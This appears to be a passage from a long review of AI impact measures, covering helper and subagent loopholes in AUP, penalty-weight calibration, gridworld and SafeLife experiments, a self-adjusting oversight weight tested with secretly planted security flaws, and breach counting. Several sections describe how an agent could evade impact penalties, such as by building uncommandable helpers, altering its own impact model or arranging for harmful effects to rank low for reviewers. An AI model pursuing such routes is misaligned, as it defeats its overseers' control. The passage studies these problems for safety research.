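In his grid world, the task is to get any robot onto a blue button, and the only auxiliary goal is to get any robot onto a red one. Each is worth 1 point, multiplied by γ for every turn it takes. The agent starts eight turns from the red button. Suppose for now that the penalty applies only to gains in ability, and that the baseline is the world where the agent never acted. If the agent is d turns from the red button, the penalty is

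max(0, γ^d − γ^8)

The short corridor to the blue button passes right beside the red one, so the agent incurs a penalty if it walks through. It could instead take a long, winding corridor, or build a second robot and send that through the short one. The table assumes γ is 0.9 and building the second robot takes five turns.

| Plan | Turns to blue button | Value of reaching it | Highest penalty in one turn |
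|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through the short corridor | 9 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Walk through the winding corridor | 28 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Build a helper and send it | 14 | 0.23 | 0 |

If the penalty weight is high, the agent does best by building the helper. The helper passes one step from the red button, but the agent is still eight turns away, so its own attainable utility hasn't changed. Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical because they depend on what one particular agent can do.

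The agent has to give up some control for this to work. If the helper obeyed orders, the agent could have it press the red button, and the formula would count that as a gain in the agent's own ability. The formula therefore favours helpers that the agent can't command, which is worrying.

An obvious repair is to add the helper's abilities to the agent's, but this requires a definition of a helper. Armstrong points out that the agent could use a boulder that rolls down the corridor. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could have achieved if it had chosen to turn. A helper with a fixed program is similar, since its program rules out turning just as the boulder's momentum does.

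With the never-acted baseline, the helper still can't head for the red button without incurring a penalty. If it did, the agent could achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting, so its attainable utility would rise. The helper may therefore gain the ability to press the button, as long as it doesn't press it. The stepwise baseline is weaker because, once the helper exists, the agent can take the null action forever. The actual state and the baseline are then identical, so the penalty is zero whatever the helper does.

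Simulating later steps doesn't necessarily fix this, because the helper might behave well only in the situations the simulation covers. Armstrong recommends using the same policy for the baseline and for the simulated steps. If that policy is to do nothing, the helper can't tell the simulated case from the real one. The stepwise baseline then restricts the helper about as much as the never-acted baseline would.

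### Why penalties on losses survive

In another version of the grid world, the helper has no legs, so the agent has to give the helper its own legs and can no longer reach the red button. If the agent was 15 turns from the button, its attainable utility falls from about 0.21 to 0, and a penalty on losses applies in full. The agent can avoid this penalty only if the helper obeys it, because it can then still have the helper press the button.

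In a shorter post, *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong concludes that a helper lets an agent become stronger than the penalty is meant to allow, but not weaker. AUP penalises both changes, so a helper has to satisfy more conditions. Armstrong compares this with keeping very little cash in his pocket while carrying a bank card, so that he could always get more. Many auxiliary goals would make the conditions harder to meet, though a very capable agent might still meet them. It also wouldn't need to eliminate the penalty, only to make it lower than it would otherwise be.

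Armstrong thinks this is a bigger problem for AUP than for relative reachability, because only AUP was supposed to limit the agent's power. But Naiff and Goel note that gaining power can also defeat relative reachability. For example, a robot with a factory that could make a perfect copy of any vase could smash every vase in town and still be able to reach every earlier state. Its score would be close to zero even if it never replaced any of them.

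The agent can lower its penalty without a helper. Armstrong explains that an agent can reduce any penalty based on what it could do later by limiting its own future abilities. If the agent in the grid world made itself unable to turn while walking, it could go straight past the red button without ever becoming more able to press it. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could persuade a person to act for it, which is another example of the second half of Turner's dilemma.

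### Attempted repairs

Turner tried replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task. He reasoned that an agent gains power to do better at its task, so it could hardly keep the formula from measuring this gain and still benefit from it. Armstrong replied that the agent could arrange the building work so that each step left it no better off than doing nothing for one step would. The agent would be exploiting the one-step comparison, as the robot does when it props the door open early.

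Krakovna objected that this version would also miss ordinary disasters. Suppose an AI system designs viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape, causing a pandemic. The pandemic wouldn't make the system any better at designing viruses, so the system would receive no penalty for it, but it would receive one for reading a biology textbook.

Turner had also suggested penalising any step that doesn't improve the agent's prospects at its task compared with doing nothing. This might catch the helper in the grid world, since the agent could already walk to the blue button in nine turns. But in the two-vase room, the first step of the long path also leaves the robot further from its best possible score, so the rule would stop the robot from walking round the vase. Turner acknowledged that the rule might be too strict.

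Naiff and Goel's 2023 review describes the problem of helpers without offering a general repair.

### Whether responsibility matters

A commenter on Armstrong's post compared the helper to a child. Whether Alice and Bob are responsible when their son Carl breaks a vase depends on his age and many other things. The commenter suspected that a robust measure would need similarly complicated rules, adapted to particular environments. Turner disagreed, saying that simple measures already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was a "red herring".

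He has a good point about what the penalty is for. Residents who want to put flowers in a vase lose the same thing whether the robot, its helper or Carl breaks it. A measure of what the residents can still do would include this loss without anyone having to assign blame. Blame also depends on facts that have little to do with the size of an effect. In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan argue that a member of a group that does harm is to blame for more of what the others did if the members share intentions, influence each other and have common knowledge.

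AUP doesn't measure what the residents can do. Its designers have to decide which abilities belong to the agent, and every inaction baseline separates what the agent changed from what would have happened anyway. Both are questions of attribution, even if nobody is assigning blame. Results from complex environments would answer Armstrong only if the agents there could have built helpers and had a reason to. His counterexample to the formula therefore stands, and Turner's claim that impact has a simple definition remains open.

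### Measuring the world instead

Helpers are less of a problem for Armstrong and Levinstein's twenty billion questions because the questions don't refer to anyone's abilities. If an AI's helper rigs an election, the variable for who wins changes just as much as if the AI had rigged it itself. Naiff and Goel say it makes no difference to such a measure whether the agent has built a subagent.

This protection depends on the baseline. With a stepwise baseline and no simulation of later steps, the penalty would miss a helper's effects, just as it misses the breakage when a robot drops a vase from a tower. To count those effects, the measure needs either a baseline in which the agent never acted or a simulation that includes what the helper will do.

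Measures of the world also tend to miss power that the agent hasn't used yet. An AI that quietly gained control of a country's power stations, without switching any of them off, might hardly affect the measured variables. AUP was designed to penalise the AI when it gained that control. Naiff and Goel agree that a more powerful agent could do more damage under the twenty billion questions, but they expect this problem to weaken the measure less than it weakens reachability.

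### When the agent's model changes

In the cases so far, the agent has calculated its impact correctly and exploited a fault in the definition. But it calculates both the baseline and the deviation with its own model of the world, so the same formula can give a different result when the model changes.

Suppose a robot can cross a room only by crushing a paper cup or breaking a vase, and the path through the cup is one step shorter. The penalty is 5 times the relative reachability score. The robot first models each object as either whole or destroyed, then learns that it could put the cup in any of three places. As with the second vase on the windowsill, the extra places raise the score for destroying the cup from 0.5 to 0.75.

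| Path | Task score | Impact, first model | Total | Impact, richer model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the cup | 6 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Through the vase | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The robot crushes the cup in training, then breaks the vase after learning something true and harmless about cups. The designers haven't changed the formula or the penalty weight, and the robot hasn't tried to cheat. A test with the first model would still have misled them about the robot's later behavior.

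Naiff and Goel suggest teaching the system about impact only after it has a good model of the world, and without changing that model. This would keep the measure stable as long as the model stayed fixed. But a robot with a fixed model can't learn about new dangers, such as a cleaning fluid that gives off poisonous fumes.

The agent might also change its model on purpose. Suppose a plan earns 10 points for the task and has an impact of 20, with a penalty weight of 1. The plan scores −10, so the agent prefers to do nothing. If the agent altered its model to predict no impact, the plan would score 10. Naiff and Goel think an agent would be even more tempted to do this than to tamper with a reward signal, because a false estimate of impact would help it achieve its goals in the real world.

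Altering the model improves the agent's score only if the agent scores each step with whatever model it has at the time. If it scores its whole plan with the model it has now, altering the model and then carrying out the plan still gives −10. Designers could in principle fix the problem by making the agent score plans this second way, but they would have to build that into every part of the calculation.

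Armstrong and Levinstein consider a similar defence, that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were too. They don't find this completely reassuring. For instance, if the designers defined the AI's probability estimates as "the output of that box over there", the AI could modify the box. It might also change how it processes information before the estimates are made.

### Many small impacts

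Suppose 1,000 farms each have a watering robot that takes 0.1% of a river's flow, and each robot may change the flow by at most 1%. Every robot stays well within its limit, but together they drain the river. The effects can also add up when the robots run at different times. If a new robot starts each year and lowers the water table by a centimetre, the table falls by a metre in a century.

The individual impacts on the river's flow at least add up to the total, but this isn't true of every effect. If all the fish die once the flow has fallen by half, each robot's impact on them is zero, because the other 999 would have killed them anyway.

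Armstrong and Levinstein's patch, which makes each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, doesn't help here. A robot that ignored the other 999 would still calculate that it was taking only 0.1% of the water and that this was harmless to the fish. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that people stop patching an idea when they can't think of any more reasons why it is unsafe, even though it may still be unsafe.

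A better fix is to compare the river with how it would be if none of the robots had acted, and to divide one limit among them all. Someone then has to decide which robots belong to the group, including those owned by rival companies. If the group also includes the farmers, each robot has a reason to stop them from using water, a problem called clinginess.

### The formulas and the concept

People recognise these cases as counterexamples because they can see that a great deal has changed even though the score is low. They are using a concept of impact to criticise the formulas. The cases therefore refute the use of easier substitutes for that concept, such as measuring one agent's abilities instead of everyone's, but they don't show that the concept itself is empty.

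Turner argued that earlier objections to AUP had turned out to be faults in particular design choices, so he expected the same of the helper problem. He admitted that the problem had survived all his other improvements, which was some evidence that it was harder. A record of repaired faults doesn't show that a correct formula exists, and it is weak support when the repairs keep producing new counterexamples.

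The dilemma about other people is a more serious problem than the helpers, because it arises whatever the formula. Any measure has to treat people's reactions somehow, and telling a threat from an innocent influence seems to require a judgement about how agents should be allowed to treat people. If so, this is another reason designers can't fully define impact without human values, even if people have a coherent concept of it.

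## What tests and statistical guarantees show about assurance

Even a perfect definition of impact would not by itself make an agent trustworthy. Somebody still has to decide how heavily impact should count against the task and check that the finished system behaves as intended. Researchers have tested impact penalties in small simulated worlds since the late 2010s, and a method published in 2026 has a mathematical bound on how often things go wrong.

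### The penalty weight

Suppose an agent can do nothing, carry out a careful plan or carry out a drastic one:

| Plan | u | R | U if μ = 2 | U if μ = 1.5 | U if μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful plan | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Drastic plan | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The designers start with a high penalty weight μ and lower it until the agent does something useful. The agent does nothing until μ falls to about 1.67, when it switches to the drastic plan. The careful plan beats doing nothing only if μ is below 1.25, and it beats the drastic plan only if μ is above 2.5, so the agent never chooses it.

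If the careful plan has an R of 0.1 instead, the agent chooses it at any weight μ between 1 and 5, so designers who lower μ slowly will find it first. As μ falls, the first plan to beat doing nothing is always the one with the most success per unit of impact. This ratio is 1.67 for the drastic plan in both cases. For the careful plan, it is 1.25 in the first case and 5 in the second.

Armstrong and Levinstein warned in 2015 that designers might spend a million steps reducing μ while the AI did nothing, then skip over the safe range with the next step. They also thought there might often be no safe range. If people can tell that the AI has done something, the news may influence later AI research, economic policy and even philosophy. An AI that can predict these effects must either do nothing or accept a large impact.

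Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the effect that people want from the impact penalty, R, so that the penalty's weight can stay high. Suppose the AI's only job is to send a message. The designers set up a random generator that sends a message if the AI is off, and the measure compares worlds in which the same message went out. The message then adds nothing to R, but an escape from the box still increases it. In another version, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and people later announce whether that stock did best. The measure compares a world where the AI's advice succeeded with one where a random pick succeeded, a 1 in 1,000 chance. Armstrong and Levinstein stress that exempting the message does not make it safe.

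Turner and colleagues were more optimistic in 2019, writing that designers can "seemingly" lower the weight until the agent becomes effective, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough. This worked in their small test environments, but whether a safe range exists depends on the available plans, and a more capable agent has more of them. Suppose the designers choose μ = 3 in the second case, where the careful plan scores 0.2. The agent then discovers that a helper could carry out the drastic plan with a measured impact of only 0.15. That plan now scores 0.55, so the agent switches to it even though the weight is unchanged.

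### Early tests in grid worlds

In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small environments that includes the box and corner described earlier. The agent sees a reward for the task but not the researchers' performance score, which takes safety into account.

Krakovna and colleagues used the same kind of hidden score in the 2019 revision of their paper. Each agent learned over 10,000 episodes, and they averaged the results over 20 runs. Without a penalty, agents scored 0 in the box environment but did well in the sushi and vase environments, which both use conveyor belts. The box environment was therefore the main test of whether a penalty could prevent damage, and agents with either the relative reachability or the attainable utility penalty scored close to perfect there. The two conveyor belt environments mostly tested whether a penalty would cause new damage.

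For each penalty in each environment, the experiments tested eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score, which limits what the results show about assurance. This is a fair way to compare measures at their best, but the designer of a real household robot has no such score. The experiments therefore show that a good weight existed, but not that anyone could have found it without already being able to measure safety.

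Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five environments, each built around one possible side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task, and the researchers subtracted 2 points, unseen by the agent, if it caused the side effect. The auxiliary goals gave every state a random score between 0 and 1. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome.

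| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

It was surprising that random goals worked, since none was about crates or people. The default was thirty goals, but five were enough. Turner and colleagues argued that if an agent's abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, they would have had to generate an enormous number of goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". The result is good evidence that these abilities rise and fall together, at least in worlds this small.

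The table is weaker evidence that AUP is better than relative reachability. The version of relative reachability it tested compared outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, and counted only losses in reachability. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's design choices. Full AUP also had a perfect model of each environment and looked nine steps ahead. An agent that learned without such a model disabled the off switch unless the penalty weight was above 1.

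These tests help reject bad formulas, since a single failure in a tiny world is enough to reveal a bad incentive. Passing them is weaker evidence, because they cover only the failures researchers had already thought of.

### A larger and less predictable world

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on the Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. A small disturbance can spread chaotically. The agent walks around the grid, creating and destroying cells, and might earn points for building patterns in marked places. The grid also contains green patterns that don't affect the reward, like the vases in the two-vase room. The side-effect score is the earth mover's distance between the green cells as the agent left them and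 as they would have been without it.

Wainwright and Eckersley thought that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in worlds this large and changeable. A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP there with just one auxiliary goal:

1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learns to compress what the agent sees into a single number.
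2. Getting a high value of this number becomes the auxiliary goal. The agent spends a million steps learning how well it could do at this goal.
3. The agent learns its task over 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changing how well it could do at the auxiliary goal. The penalty weight rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

They compared this agent with one trained by PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without a penalty.

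| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, usually without reducing the agent's reward much. Turner and colleagues tuned the settings, including the penalty weight, on the first task only and used the same settings for the other three.

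An agent with a much cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the starting state, avoided side effects about as well as AUP or better in the first three tasks, though it earned less reward. In the fourth task, where the world changes by itself, this agent moved erratically and usually earned no reward. AUP's advantage therefore appeared mainly in the task where comparison with the starting state was expected to fail.

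Turner and colleagues also report several limits. The agent was more cautious with a maximum weight of 0.5 and stopped moving altogether at still higher weights. The table shows results for agents tested on the same grids they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase when agents trained on a wider variety of grids. The penalty also does not prevent serious mistakes during training, which is a problem for Barnett's idea of using it as a safety protocol at that stage. A reduction of between a quarter and three quarters is a real improvement, but it is an average and does not limit the worst case.

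### How side effects change with ability

Developers often test a system and then keep training it. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021), in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, studied how further training changes side effects in SafeLife. They trained agents with PPO and another common algorithm, DQN, without an impact penalty, and tested each agent on 13,000 episodes. The side-effect score is 0 if the agent left all the green cells alone and 1 if it destroyed them all.

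| Agent | Training steps | Levels passed | Average side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | None | 10% | 0.69 |
| DQN | 5 million | 4% | 0.23 |
| DQN | 30 million | 30% | 0.25 |
| PPO | 5 million | 68% | 0.32 |
| PPO | 30 million | 71% | 0.24 |

The agent that passed the fewest levels had the lowest side-effect score. More training made DQN much better at the task without making it safer. For PPO, side effects increased as the agent's reward rose from zero to about 40% of the maximum, then decreased as the reward approached the maximum. Burden and colleagues suspect that episodes are most dangerous when the agent only partly knows what to do.

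Agents also caused more side effects in longer episodes, and PPO agents caused more when they explored more of the grid. The random agent did little damage in the episodes where it explored most, but these were mainly on small grids with no green cells to disturb. Burden and colleagues conclude that side effects depend heavily on how the size and complexity of the environment compare with the agent's ability. A good test result for one version of an agent in one kind of environment may therefore not hold for the next version or in a different environment.

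### A weight that adjusts itself

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, does not require choosing the right weight in advance. It keeps the form of AUP but replaces attainable utility with scores from a group of overseers, so nobody has to calculate how well the agent could pursue dozens of auxiliary goals. An overseer can be any program that scores a proposed action, such as a small language model that rates how suspicious a piece of code looks.

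At each step, the agent proposes several actions and rates each one for usefulness. One of the candidates is a cautious default, a₀, such as leaving the decision to a person. The penalty for action a in state s is

Δ(s, a) = Σ_i |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

where q_i is the score from overseer i. The system takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λ_t Δ(s, a), where U is the agent's own rating and λ_t is the current penalty weight. It then observes the loss ℓ_t, which is 0 if nothing went wrong and at most 1, and updates the weight:

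λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

Here α is the average loss the designers will accept, and η sets how fast the weight changes. Suppose α is 0.05, η is 0.3 and every violation counts as a loss of 1. Each violation then raises the weight by 0.285, and each safe step lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 safe steps to cancel one violation. If violations happen more often than one step in twenty, the weight keeps rising until the agent falls back on the default.

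Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss up to step t is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ_0)/η + 1)/(t + 1)

where λ_0 is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always chooses the default. If λ̄ is 3 and λ_0 is 0, the example's upper limit is 16% after 100 steps, 6.1% after 1,000 and 5.1% after 10,000. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary, but it relies on several assumptions:

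- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The default action never causes a loss.
- At least one overseer gives each other action a different score from the default.
- The system learns the exact loss immediately after each step.

They also show what happens when the last assumption fails. If reports of losses reach the system up to D steps late, the limit rises by at most D/(t + 1). Random errors that average to zero matter less over time, but the effect of consistent errors does not disappear. For example, if reports of half the violations never reach the system, a target of 5% could allow a true rate of about 10%.

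The bound can hold even if the overseers score actions badly. Suppose they score every action as differing from the default by 1, whether it fixes a spelling mistake or deletes a database. All the assumptions can still be true, and the weight will rise after violations until the agent chooses the default. The agent will just do less useful work than it could with better overseers.

The guarantee therefore comes from having a safe default and someone who notices violations. It doesn't depend on Δ being a good measure of impact, so this form of assurance doesn't need the clarity of step 4 in the original argument.

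Poor overseers can also make the system slow to react. Suppose the agent rates a harmful action 1 point above the default, but the overseers' scores for the two differ by only 0.01. The weight then has to reach 100 before the agent stops taking that action. With η at 0.3, the bound allows up to 334 violations beyond the share the target allows. Overman and Bayati construct a simple case in which the agent takes the harmful action at every step until the weight is high enough, so the delay can actually occur and is not just an artifact of a loose bound.

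The bound also limits the average loss, with each step's loss capped at 1. Wiping out a hospital's records counts as one violation, and raising the weight afterwards will not restore them. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Harm and impact are most strongly linked in these cases, so the bound is least useful where the case for impact measures is strongest.

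### Tests of the adjustable weight

In the main experiment, a language model tried to fix 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. It wrote three patches for each problem, one with a large amount of work, one with a medium amount and one with a small amount. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw into the patch that took the most work, which also had the highest usefulness rating. The patch that took the least work was the default. Ten copies of a weaker model each saw the patches and four random files from the project, then rated how safe each patch looked.

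| Method | Flawed patches accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system kept close to its targets, but safety greatly reduced the number of problems it solved. At a target of 5%, its solve rate was only 2.3 percentage points higher than the default's and about half that of the agent without oversight. The medium patch never contained a planted flaw, so always choosing it would also have been perfectly safe in this experiment. The main results don't include that rule for comparison, so it is hard to judge how much the overseers contributed.

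Other tests support the view that the feedback accounts for most of the effect. With a different family of models and a target of 5%, the rate was 4.7% with ten overseers and 7.1% with one. In an earlier version of the experiment, the system blocked 79% of the planted flaws at this target, but it fell back on the default for two thirds of all problems.

The adjustment was most useful when conditions changed. Overman and Bayati raised the chance of a planted flaw from 20% to 80% partway through a run. With a 5% target, their method let through 6.1% during the dangerous period. A majority vote among the overseers, with a threshold that also changed over time, let through 18.2%.

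They also used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. In one game, a target of 10% reduced violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, while the average reward fell only from 54 to 49. In another, the same target reduced violations from 30% to 8.2%, but the reward fell by about a quarter. A language model identified the violations in both games, so any mistakes it made would affect these rates.

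Both experiments gave the system information it would often lack in practice. The researchers knew which patches they had sabotaged and could report every violation immediately. A real company might not discover a security flaw until someone exploited it months later.

One test compared ordinary AUP, which uses a fixed weight, with the adjustable version. An agent crossed a grid inhabited by animals, which were common in summer and rare in winter, and any step that harmed at least one animal counted as a violation. Averaged over longer runs, ordinary AUP had a violation rate of 22.5% and earned 62 points, while the adjustable version had a rate of 22.9% and earned 70. The adjustable version's violation rate also varied much less between runs.

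Overman and Bayati then followed both agents for 70 steps in each season. The fixed-weight agent did 88 units of harm in summer and 19 in winter, for a total of 107. The adjustable-weight agent did 61 and 55, for a total of 116. Two short runs are not enough to prove that the new method does more harm, but they illustrate how it can meet a target for the number of harmful steps without reducing the total harm, even though an impact measure is supposed to measure the size of effects.

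### Counting breaches of scope

Tests of current AI agents mostly do not use a general measure of impact. They count the times an agent goes beyond what the user allowed. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, which found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, defines the damage as a set:

damage = changes made − changes authorised

A program replays the agent's changes and compares them with the list, so no person or language model has to judge whether they were acceptable. If the user asked the agent to cancel one meeting and it cancelled the whole series, cancelling the other meetings is a breach.

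With this simple method, large differences appeared between models that were about equally good at the tasks. The eleven models completed between 86% and 96% of the tasks, but they made unauthorised changes in anywhere from 5.5% to 25.9% of their runs. The model that completed the most tasks made them in 12.4% of its runs. Unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the item was part of a linked set, such as a series of meetings or a chain of emails, as when it stood alone.

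The UK AI Security Institute's count of August 2026 is another example of this approach: 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

Counting breaches can overstate or understate an agent's impact. Adding an unrequested comment to a support ticket is a breach, but it has hardly any impact. If a manager mistakenly tells an agent to delete a company's only backups, the agent can do enormous damage without committing a breach. *Task Success Is Not Enough* records whether an unauthorised change reached anyone outside the workspace, which happened in 7.6% of runs, but it does not try to measure how severe the consequences were.

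Severity matters partly because people can't always repair the damage. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a filter can catch a harmful sentence from a language model, but nobody can "unfilter" an email that an agent has already sent. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) brings back part of the older idea of measuring impact by sorting agents' actions into classes of reversibility, and it cites relative reachability. A developer could use these classes to see that sending an email deserves more caution than drafting one, even if the agent is permitted to do both.

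Counting breaches is practical for common mistakes but not for rare catastrophes, a limit that is also the main weakness of the self-adjusting weight. If an agent had no breaches in 122 independent runs, we could be 95% confident that its true breach rate was below about 2.4%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, we would need about three million clean runs. Those runs would also have to resemble real use, and the agent would have to behave the same way when nobody was testing it.

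### Ranking effects for human review

An impact measure might still help people even if nobody trusts it enough to build it into an agent's objective. Yudkowsky suggests ranking a plan's consequences by size so that operators can check the largest ones first. This needs no penalty weight and much less accuracy than a penalty would. For example, multiplying every score by ten would change how a penalised agent behaves without affecting the ranking.

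Suppose an agent plans to reorganise a company's files and predicts 5,000 changes, but a manager only has time to read 20. One change would delete the only copy of the payroll records. The measure only has to rank this change in the top 20 for the manager to see and reject it. It doesn't have to identify losing payroll records as bad, because the manager judges that.

The ranking fails if it puts the deletion in 400th place, and a general measure could easily rank a small but serious harm, such as the patient's poisoning, that low. The ranking could also fail if the agent deleted the records one employee at a time, unless the measure grouped these deletions together. The list would omit any effect that the agent's model doesn't predict. If the agent chose plans by how likely the manager was to approve them, it would have a reason to find plans whose worst effects ranked low. By Goodhart's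 law, the list would then become less reliable as the agent got better at winning approval.

It would be fairly easy to test whether an impact measure helps people review an agent's plans. Researchers could plant a harmful change in a long plan and give reviewers a list of the plan's changes, either sorted by the measure or in random order. If reviewers caught the harmful change more often with the sorted list, the measure would have improved oversight, even if it was too crude to use as a penalty.
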